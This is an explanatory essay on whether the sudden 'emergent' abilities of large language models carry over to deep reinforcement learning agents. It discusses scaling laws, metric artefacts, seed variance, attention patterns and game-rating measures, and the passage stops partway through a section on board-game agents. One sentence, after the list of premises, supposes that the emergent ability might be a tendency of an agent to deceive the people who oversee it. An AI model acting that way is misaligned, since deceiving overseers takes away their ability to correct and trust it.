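# Do the sudden gains of large language models carry over to deep reinforcement learning agents?

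## Emergent abilities, reinforcement learning agents and the inference between them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Some abilities that smaller models lacked, such as adding three-digit numbers, appeared in larger ones. Researchers call these emergent abilities. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network learns by trial and error to collect more rewards as an agent in a game or simulated world. Deep RL agents have reached the top level of play in complex video games with networks far smaller than those of language models. This contrast has encouraged people to expect that a game-playing agent would also suddenly gain new abilities if its network were large enough.

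The expectation that sudden gains will carry over rests on an analogy between training large language models and training deep reinforcement learning agents. The two kinds of training differ in what the network learns from and in how researchers score the result.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 1/4 and about 0.69 if it was 1/2. The program shifts the network's weights, also called parameters, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens. The text is fixed before training begins, so the model's outputs don't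 affect what it reads next.

Averaged over text that the model has not seen, this loss falls very regularly as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss L follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Whatever the starting size, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84, as long as data and training time do not run short. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar total size.

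### Abilities that appear at a certain size

A smooth loss does not guarantee that each ability improves smoothly. The usual starting point is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent when "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper adds that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against scale, the curve stays near the level of random guessing and then climbs well above it. Scale here means either the number of parameters or the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The two usually grow together within a family of models, so the curves look much the same on either axis, and comparing them cannot establish which of the two caused the improvement.

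Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the experimenter gives the model a few solved problems and an unsolved one to continue from, without changing its weights. Tested this way, OpenAI's GPT-3 models first rose above chance on three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² training FLOPs. Four- and five-digit sums required 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM rose above chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, only at 540 billion. At the other extreme, writing out the intermediate steps of an eight-digit addition began to help Google's LaMDA at 40 million parameters, after extra training on that format.

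These thresholds mark where performance first rises above its floor, which can be well short of competence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported a large jump in arithmetic between the 13-billion-parameter model and the 175-billion-parameter one, but the larger model still got only 80.2% of three-digit additions right.

Wei and colleagues caution that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed. GPT-3 improved sharply on an arithmetic test at 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA needed 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion stayed close to it, possibly in part because PaLM had better training data and encoded digits differently. The thresholds have since fallen a long way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lists four models, three of them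 with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, that score between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition without special training in arithmetic. Scores also depend on how a model is used. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) scored additions on whether the first 15 significant digits were right, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 64.4% without a reasoning phase and 92.0% with one. The 13-billion-parameter threshold for arithmetic therefore describes one family of models in 2020, under one kind of test.

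*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the definition almost unchanged, and includes the objection that some of the jumps come from the choice of metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also contrasts abrupt abilities with a smoothly falling loss. It cites a hypothesis that would reconcile the two, in which a model learns many small skills, each one abruptly, and the sum of these jumps looks like a smooth curve.

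### How a game-playing agent learns

Reinforcement learning agents learn by interacting with an environment rather than by copying text. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this interaction as a loop. The agent receives an observation, its policy (the rule that maps what it has observed to an action) selects an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, a single number. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network.

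OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, is an example of a deep reinforcement learning agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent received about 16,000 numbers at each step, such as the positions and health of units, and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. One game lasted about 20,000 steps. The goal was to win, but the result comes only at the end of a game, so the team also rewarded events along the way, such as collecting resources. Team members drew up the list of rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game.

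The return is the total reward that an agent collects in one episode, for instance one game. Training algorithms usually give later rewards less weight, through a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead counts as 0.86. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Many agents split the learning between an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates V(s), the return that the agent can expect from situation s onwards. Suppose the agent acts in situation s, receives reward r and lands in situation s′. The critic now has a better-informed estimate of what s was worth, namely r + γV(s′), and it moves its old estimate a small step η towards the new one:

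V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

If the difference in brackets is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and the training algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it; a negative difference makes the action less likely. The critic's target includes the critic's own estimate of s′, so the target changes as the critic learns. A language model doesn't have this problem, because the next word of a book stays the same when the model's weights change.

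The experience comes from play. Many agents store it in a replay buffer, a memory of recent steps from which the training program draws batches. In competitive games, the agent often plays against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Playing only the latest version can make an agent cycle through strategies without improving, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found with AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II.

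An agent thus produces its own training data, and the data change whenever its policy does. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to doubt that the regularities of language models carry over. Their other reason is that cross-entropy has a clear meaning in information theory, while designers often put rewards together ad hoc, so the return may not rise smoothly even when learning does. They fitted predictive laws in the two games they tested, but they argue against expecting such laws for every environment. In their survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025) call the extension of scaling laws to deep RL "nascent".

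### How large the networks are

RL networks typically have 2 to 5 layers when the agent's input is a short list of numbers, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the language model Llama 3, which they describe as having hundreds of layers. A network with four layers of 256 units each has a few hundred thousand parameters. The best-known game agents are much larger, but still small compared with a language model.

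| System | How it learned | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II, 2019) | imitation of human games, then RL | 139 million |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2, 2019) | RL with self-play | about 159 million |
| AdA (varied simulated tasks, 2023) | RL | about 500 million |
| Imitation model for 3D games (2026) | imitation of human play | up to 1.2 billion |
| GPT-3 (text, 2020) | next-token prediction | 175 billion |
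| PaLM (text, 2022) | next-token prediction | 540 billion |

Some of these entries need qualification. AlphaStar first learned from human games, which its designers found critical to its success. Its 139 million parameters also include a critic used only in training. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a smaller StarCraft agent, divides that total into 55 million for the actor and 84 million for the critic. The 1.2-billion-parameter model from *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) plays games but learned by copying people, so its training is closer to a language model's than to an RL agent's.

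The gap is much narrower in compute. OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 6.7 × 10²² FLOPs. That is almost three times what the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed to reach the threshold for three-digit arithmetic, though OpenAI Five had about one eightieth as many parameters. Its developers used this compute to play an enormous number of games. So RL agents are not small simply because they are trained with little compute. Their small size does mean that there is little evidence from agents at larger network sizes. But there is no single size at which all neural networks begin to acquire abilities. Writing out intermediate steps began to help LaMDA at 40 million parameters, fewer than OpenAI Five had.

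### The inference

Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, a newsletter essay from early 2023, begins with the idea that scaling could bring emergent capabilities to RL, but ends by naming environments, generalization and exploration as the field's central problems, ahead of scaling. Wang and colleagues treat it as an open question whether larger RL networks can produce jumps like those in language and vision. Earlier attempts, they write, mostly brought small gains on tasks where small networks already had some success, but their own very deep networks did show jumps.

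The analogy is worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, when GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but PaLM later succeeded with a broadly similar design and far more scale. Failure at today's sizes is therefore weak evidence that larger models will also fail. Second, at least one ability familiar from language models has appeared in an RL agent. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) presents AdA, an agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. AdA adapts better with more parameters, but this is a weaker finding than an ability that is absent in smaller agents and suddenly appears in larger ones.

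In its short form the argument runs: language models gained ability X at scale, agents are neural networks too, so larger agents will gain X or something like it. That does not follow. A network that sorts photographs is a neural network too, and nobody expects it to start adding numbers once it is big enough. The agent has to resemble the language model in whatever made X appear, and spelling this out takes more premises, each of which can fail separately:

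1. Language models gained X suddenly as they grew, which depends on whether the ability jumped or only the score.
2. A similar jump in an agent would be visible, which depends on the measure, since return reflects the designers' choice of rewards.
3. The jumps already seen in agents came from larger networks, and not from longer training of a network of fixed size.
4. A larger agent network learns at least as well as a smaller one, so that a comparison between them is a comparison of size and not of failed training.
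5. Enlarging an agent's network can produce new behaviour suddenly, for which experiments with network depth are the clearest evidence.
6. The smaller network cannot represent X and the larger one can.
7. The agent's tasks call for X, as predicting text calls for some arithmetic and steering a hero through Dota 2 mostly does not.
8. Therefore an agent with a large enough network will suddenly gain X, or something like it.

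X can be something nobody wants, such as a tendency to deceive the people who oversee the agent. Predicting that this tendency will appear suddenly in a larger agent requires the same seven premises.

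## Check what changed suddenly in the language model

The inference starts from a graph where a language model's score for some ability stays flat and then climbs steeply. At least three different processes can produce such a graph, and they have different consequences for a game-playing agent.

A sudden gain may come from the metric, if the model improves steadily but the scoring rule hides its early progress. It may also come from chance, since one training run can produce the ability while another of the same size does not, and a larger size raises the share of runs that succeed. Or it may come from an internal component that is hard to learn and gives the network the ability once learned.

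These explanations are compatible, but each has its own test. A component that is hard to find may well appear in only some runs, and an all-or-nothing score can make the result look even more sudden.

| Account | What changes as models grow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The probability of getting each token right rises smoothly | Score the same answers again with partial credit |
| Chance | The share of training runs that learn the ability rises | Train many seeds at every size |
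| Mechanism | The network learns a particular component sooner and more often | Find the component and insert it into a model that lacks the ability |

### When the scoring rule makes the jump

Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

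| Per-token accuracy | Exact matches | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the top row to the bottom row, per-token accuracy rises by about a quarter, while the exact-match score grows more than eightfold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this effect accounts for many reported emergent abilities. They acknowledge that mistakes within an answer are not independent, so the formula gives the shape of the curve but not its exact values.

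Small test sets make the problem worse because they often miss rare successes. A model with p = 0.5 gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,024 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When only exact matches counted as correct, performance showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same outputs by the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions, and on this larger test every model scored above chance even under exact match.

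They found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that awards a point only if the right option receives the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA, they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. BIG-Bench is also so large that a few jumps may appear by accident. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, or some 88,000 combinations.

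The most useful result for agents comes from image-processing networks. A small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across an image, recognised handwritten digits with an accuracy that rose smoothly with its size. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted a success only if the network classified a whole set of digits correctly, the score jumped instead. They produced another jump in a single-hidden-layer network that compresses and reconstructs photographs, by counting only the reconstructions whose error fell below a cut-off. Jumps of this kind therefore carry over to other architectures, and a suitable score could produce one in an agent too. The agent would have no new ability in that case, and the underlying smooth measure would be the one to extrapolate.

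### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the emergent abilities reported in language models are mirages, but they don't claim that language models have no emergent abilities. Only one of the two replies to them helps the inference.

The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* accepts the arithmetic but argues that the jumps still matter. An athlete's jumping height grows gradually with training, while the probability of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because one wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. People also may not know how to split a task into simpler, predictable steps until they have solved it, so they could predict a larger model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve. This is a good reason to expect surprises from larger models, but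 not to think that anything changed abruptly inside them.

The other reply is that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of texts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the rate for guessing, until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. A Chinese exam test and two sets of mathematical word problems had roughly the same threshold. For the two exam tests, they also recorded the probability that the model gave to the right option, a continuous measure that can register slight progress. This probability also began to rise only after the loss fell below the threshold.

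The Brier score results were less clear because the score also improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues answer that a better Brier score does not always mean progress on the task, and a short calculation supports this. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an expected Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores half that, 0.75, even though neither model has any information about the answer. Anyone who rescores a sudden gain with another metric should therefore check that the metric reflects the ability and not just how confident the model is.

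Even so, this evidence supports a weaker claim than a leap at a certain model size. Only the departure from chance was sudden, and performance climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold. Du and colleagues also found that their models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve of performance against loss, so a small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did as well as a large one. The threshold is therefore a level of loss rather than a model size, and deep RL agents have no counterpart to this loss, which is measured on a fixed body of text.

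*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and in a model's internal representations during training. They don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism.

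### When chance makes the jump

Graphs of performance against model size usually show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, did hundreds of runs and found that the performance of models of the same size can fall into two clusters.

In their main example, they trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at every model size. The smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. At larger sizes, some runs succeeded and others stayed near zero accuracy, with few in between. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. A graph with one run per size tends to follow the most common result, so it shows a jump even when the chance of success has risen gradually.

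The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so exact matching did not produce them.

These experiments still showed a real threshold. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when width was varied instead, fewer than two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier text.) Successful runs appeared abruptly at this minimum, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, which is where an ordinary graph would show the ability emerging.

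Training large models hundreds of times costs too much, so for a more realistic test the team used two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and retrained 80 copies of each model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The larger model's copies all scored roughly 25% or more. This shows that the clusters also occur in larger models, though the ability involved is mostly answering a multiple-choice question with one of the options. The copies also shared most of their starting weights, unlike models trained from scratch.

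For anyone comparing network sizes, the practical consequence is a matter of counting. If a fraction q of runs succeeds, the probability that n runs all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.2:

- one run misses the ability 80% of the time;
- five runs miss it 33% of the time;
- fourteen runs miss it about 4% of the time.

An experimenter who trains five seeds of a small network and sees all five fail can't conclude that the network is too small. At the usual 5% level, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. If only one run in twenty succeeds, the experimenter needs 59 seeds to bring the risk of missing the ability below 5%.

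The opposite mistake is to see a jump that isn't there. Suppose 20% of runs succeed with a small network and 80% with a large one. An experimenter who trains one of each has a 64% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, and may report that the ability appears with size. But the small network can learn it too, and a few more runs would probably have shown this. Using the same seed for both sizes does not help because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights it produces in networks of different sizes are not meaningfully related.

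Averages can also mislead. A mean score of 50% could come from ten runs that each half-learned the task, or from five that mastered it and five that learned nothing. Plotting every run distinguishes these cases. If chance explains the jump in the language model, the corresponding claim about an agent is that a larger network would learn X more often. That claim is far less dramatic than the original, and an experimenter can test part of it on small networks by training them with more random seeds.

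### When a component is hard to learn

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues, examines the model's internals to find out why a run succeeds, since neither the scoring rule nor the odds explain it.

Most large language models are transformers, networks built around attention. At each position in the text, an attention head gives every position so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights. If the weights are all equal, the head averages the information. In a sparse pattern, nearly all the weight is on a few positions, such as the token just before the current one.

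Baherwani and colleagues studied the Pythia models, a family of language models whose developers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model reads a string and then the same string without its last token, which it has to supply. All ten seeds learned this at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some never did at the smaller sizes. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

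Within a single run, the probability the model gave to the right token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so the scoring rule can't have created this jump. At the same time, some attention heads changed from nearly uniform weights to recognisable patterns. One began to attend to the previous token, and another to the token the model had to copy.

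A coincidence in time does not show that the attention patterns caused the improvement, so the team ran a patching test:

1. They took the first checkpoint that could do the task and the one just before it, which could not.
2. They ran the later checkpoint on the task and recorded where each head directed its attention.
3. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text, but forced one head at a time to use the recorded pattern, and noted how much the probability of the right token rose.
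4. They then imposed the patterns of the most effective heads together, up to 16 of them.

With the patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. The rest of the network was evidently ready but had lacked the right attention patterns. The team found similar results for three other abilities: repeating a phrase from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

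The test compares two checkpoints at most 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000, so it identifies only the last piece the model was missing, not everything the ability requires. The models also had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Each measurement used a single example. The models became able to solve different examples of the same task at different times, so an average over many examples would have shown a less abrupt change.

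In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers of identical design and recorded when each one formed a head that attends to the previous token. These times predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would learn to continue a repeated sequence (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. He then built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful on its own, and blocked the models from learning to continue repeated sequences. The head still formed, so the forecast wrongly predicted the ability in all ten runs. A component can therefore be necessary for an ability but not sufficient.

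To find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues used an artificial task, the linear-map task, in which they knew the right pattern. The model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the old ones. It is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model must learn which three matter, and knowing only two of them doesn't help because the third can always flip the answer.

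A transformer with one layer made no visible progress for long stretches, then improved in sudden jumps. At each jump, it learned the right positions for one output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards those positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, which confirms that finding the pattern was the bottleneck. The difficulty depended on how many positions mattered. With 32 bits, the transformers learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them. Those two cases also have few possible patterns: there is only one way to choose all 32 positions, but about 600 million ways to choose 16.

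The effect of size also depended on which part of the model grew. More attention heads helped, possibly because each head searches for a pattern on its own. More layers did not help on the linear-map task, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. So even among transformers, added size helps only if it adds more of the parts that do the searching.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

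*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the hypothesis that many abruptly learned skills add up to a smoothly falling loss. In this model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. The k-th skill learned is needed for prediction with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), a power law in which α is a small positive number.

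If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, a model with the first n skills has a loss of

L(n) = L_∞ + c · n^−α

where L_∞ is the loss that would remain with every skill in place and c is a constant. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to network size, and the loss follows a power law in size. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083, close to the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. Each skill arrives in a jump, but one more skill among thousands hardly moves the total.

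Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 500 small odd-or-even puzzles, some far more common in the training data than others. Networks below roughly a certain size failed at a given puzzle and larger ones succeeded, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sharp drops may be noise, since they had only one run per size, and that a smooth underlying process might describe language models more simply.

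Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that such a sum of jumps can arise in ordinary training. They analysed a two-layer network that learns to imitate a target made of many separate features. The network makes almost no progress on each feature for a long time and then learns it in a short interval, with weaker features taking longer. Together, these steps make the total error fall as a power law. The proof covers idealised random data and jumps that occur during training.

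The quantization model also implies that a steadily improving average can hide abrupt changes in individual abilities, in an agent as much as in a language model. But the order in which skills are learned depends on how often the training data require them, and for an agent those frequencies change during training.

### What follows for an agent without attention

Suppose X jumped in a language model because the model had to find a sparse attention pattern. Convolutional and plain feed-forward agents have no attention heads, so they have no such pattern to find, and the jump in the language model gives no direct reason to expect a similar jump in them. A transformer-based agent is closer to the original case if its task also requires such a pattern.

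One objection is that other architectures may have hard-to-learn patterns of their own. Baherwani and colleagues' comparison with the MLP-Mixer provides some evidence on this. The MLP-Mixer has no attention and combines information from different positions through learned weights that stay the same for every input. On the linear-map task it learned about ten times as fast as the transformer, and with 32 bits it still made progress when every other architecture they tried was stuck.

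On their other artificial task, the transformer did better than the Mixer. The model is given successive states of a row of cells and must work out the rule that determines each new cell from a small neighbourhood in the previous state. The transformer probably did better because it can express "look at the neighbouring cells" once for all positions, while the Mixer has to learn it separately for each. The two networks therefore have difficulty with different patterns. A convolutional network would presumably have an advantage on this task, since its filters operate on neighbouring cells from the start.

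Some patterns are hard for plain feed-forward networks to learn too. The networks that solved Michaud and colleagues' 500 puzzles had one hidden layer and no attention, and they showed sudden gains with size. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied the same kind of puzzle in two-layer networks, with 50 runs for each combination of width and amount of data. Wider networks could succeed with less data. The explanation is again a search, in which each neuron starts with random weights and a few happen to start in a good position to find the relevant inputs. A wider network has more of these neurons. Baherwani and colleagues suspect something very similar about attention heads, which would make success a matter of chance in both cases.

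An agent without attention could therefore improve suddenly as its network grows, as the objection says. But we still can't infer that it will from the language model's jump. The agent's jump would depend on a pattern that is hard for its network to learn and necessary for its task, and the language model's jump doesn't show which patterns are hard for that network or which ones the task requires. The training program in these puzzles also compares every output with the right answer, whereas an agent's rewards often come late. The agent could therefore fail to find a pattern even if its network is wide enough to contain plenty of lucky neurons.

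## Choose a measure on which a jump in a game agent means something

Even if an ability did jump in a language model, researchers would need a measure that could show a similar jump in an agent. They usually measure return, which depends on how many points designers assign to each event. Return can therefore jump while an agent improves steadily, or barely change while the agent learns something important.

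### Why return can jump when skill does not

StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooting game from Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 points for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) point out in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach an average return of 5 or 10, but little more skill to reach 15 or 20.

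A simplified level shows how this can happen. Suppose the level has 20 enemies, the agent destroys each one with probability p, and its first failure ends the episode. The expected return is then

p + p² + … + p²⁰ + 10p²⁰

| Success per enemy (p) | Chance of finishing the level | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 9.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 15.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 26.2 |

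From the top row to the bottom row, the success rate per enemy rises by about a quarter, while the return rises more than sixfold. The return rises faster because successes compound, as they do under exact-match scoring, and the bonus at the end widens the gap.

Designers can also change the shape of the curve by changing how a game awards points. In the survival game Craftax, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and weapons, and fights its way down through nine floors. It earns points the first time it completes each of 65 achievements in an episode. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report in *Craftax* that in early experiments, when every achievement was worth 1 point, agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons and learned to stay out. The designers therefore raised the value of the harder achievements, so achievements are now worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, for a total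 of 226. The same play earns a different return under each scheme, and a steep stretch in the curve may only mean that the agents have reached the 8-point achievements.

### Intrinsic performance: counting in compute

Hilton and colleagues proposed to replace the return with the amount of training compute needed to achieve it. They train a family of networks of different sizes in the same way. The intrinsic performance of an agent is the least compute with which a network of any size in that family reaches the same average return. An experimenter can find it in three steps:

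1. Train every size of network and plot its return against the compute spent so far.
2. At each level of compute, note the best return that any size has reached. These points form the compute-efficient frontier.
3. Take the return of the agent in question and look up the compute at which the frontier first reaches it.

Suppose the frontier reaches a return of 10 at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and a return of 20 at 5 × 10¹⁵. An agent that goes from 10 to 20 has doubled its return, but its intrinsic performance has risen by only 25%, because the second ten points require only 10¹⁵ more FLOPs.

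With this measure, the learning curves became regular. Intrinsic performance I followed a power law in the number of parameters N and the number of interactions E, which are the steps the agent takes in its environment:

I^−β = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

The remaining symbols are positive constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each term on the right represents a shortage of either experience or network size. If the agent has unlimited experience, the term with E vanishes and only network size limits performance. Likewise, only experience limits performance if the network is unlimited in size.

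The equation also shows how to divide a fixed budget. Training compute C is roughly proportional to N × E, so doubling the network halves the experience it can learn from. The best network size then grows as

N ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E))

If the two exponents are equal, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a network ten times as large. Hilton and colleagues measured growth exponents between about 0.40 and 0.65 in the Procgen games and about 0.76 in Dota 2. With the Dota 2 exponent, the same increase in compute would call for a network 33 times as large. They advise against relying on the exact values, partly because they took snapshots from long runs instead of training separately for each budget.

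The power law fitted the results on three quite different kinds of task, once the researchers left out the beginning of training. They used the Procgen games StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode, with networks from 1/64 to 8 times the usual size. They also used a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and an artificial task in which the agent earns a point for each handwritten digit it labels correctly.

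Part of this regularity is true by definition. On the frontier, intrinsic performance equals compute, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line whatever the agents do. Even if the best return jumped from 10 to 20 after 1% more compute, intrinsic performance would rise by only 1%, so the measure removes real jumps as well as false ones. Only the learning curves of individual model sizes could have contradicted the power law, and they did not.

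Intrinsic performance is therefore good for comparing network sizes. Hilton and colleagues estimated from the StarPilot curves that an infinitely wide network would need about half as many interactions as their largest one to reach the same final return. But the measure cannot predict returns beyond the range already tested, which is where any ability that no agent has yet shown would appear. The equation may imply that a larger agent will match the best agent that can be trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs, but nobody knows what return that is until somebody has trained an agent with that much compute.

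Some games have a measure that extrapolates better. In CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points per episode if it collects the coin and nothing otherwise. The ratio of failures to successes is therefore (10 − R)/R, where R is the average return. In the easy mode, this ratio fell in proportion to I^−0.40, so ten times the compute cut it by about 60%. For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating based on wins against other players. TrueSkill also followed the power law, except among the strongest agents.

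### Elo ratings for agents that play each other

The best-known rating of this kind is Elo, which comes from chess. If player A has rating r_A and player B has r_B, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a win, is

1/(1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

Elo predicts a win rate of 50% between agents with equal ratings, 64% for an agent with a lead of 100 points, and 91% for one with a lead of 400. When Elo rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute gives the new agents the same win rate against the previous ones. Unlike a jump in game points, a jump in Elo would have a plain meaning, which is that agents just above some level of compute beat those just below it far more often than the trend implies.

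Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, looked for such jumps in agents trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for learning board games through self-play, in which a neural network guides a search through possible future moves. The agents played Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones found no spikes in performance of the kind that might have meant a network had hit on a key insight. Elo rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games.

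On each board, the best agents stayed at the level of random play until compute reached a certain minimum. Their Elo then rose steadily and flattened again at perfect play. This pattern was predictable from the smaller boards, even though a flat stretch followed by a rise looks like the graph of an emergent ability. Each increase in board size, such as from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6, multiplied the minimum by about four and the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Researchers could therefore have used the smaller boards to estimate where random play would end on the largest board, even if all their agents on that board were still too weak to show any improvement. Jones adds that the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

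Jones varied compute by changing network width, network depth and training length together. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) isolated network size by training AlphaZero agents for a fixed, ample number of steps. The agents played Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. Their networks had layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and each size was trained with six random seeds.

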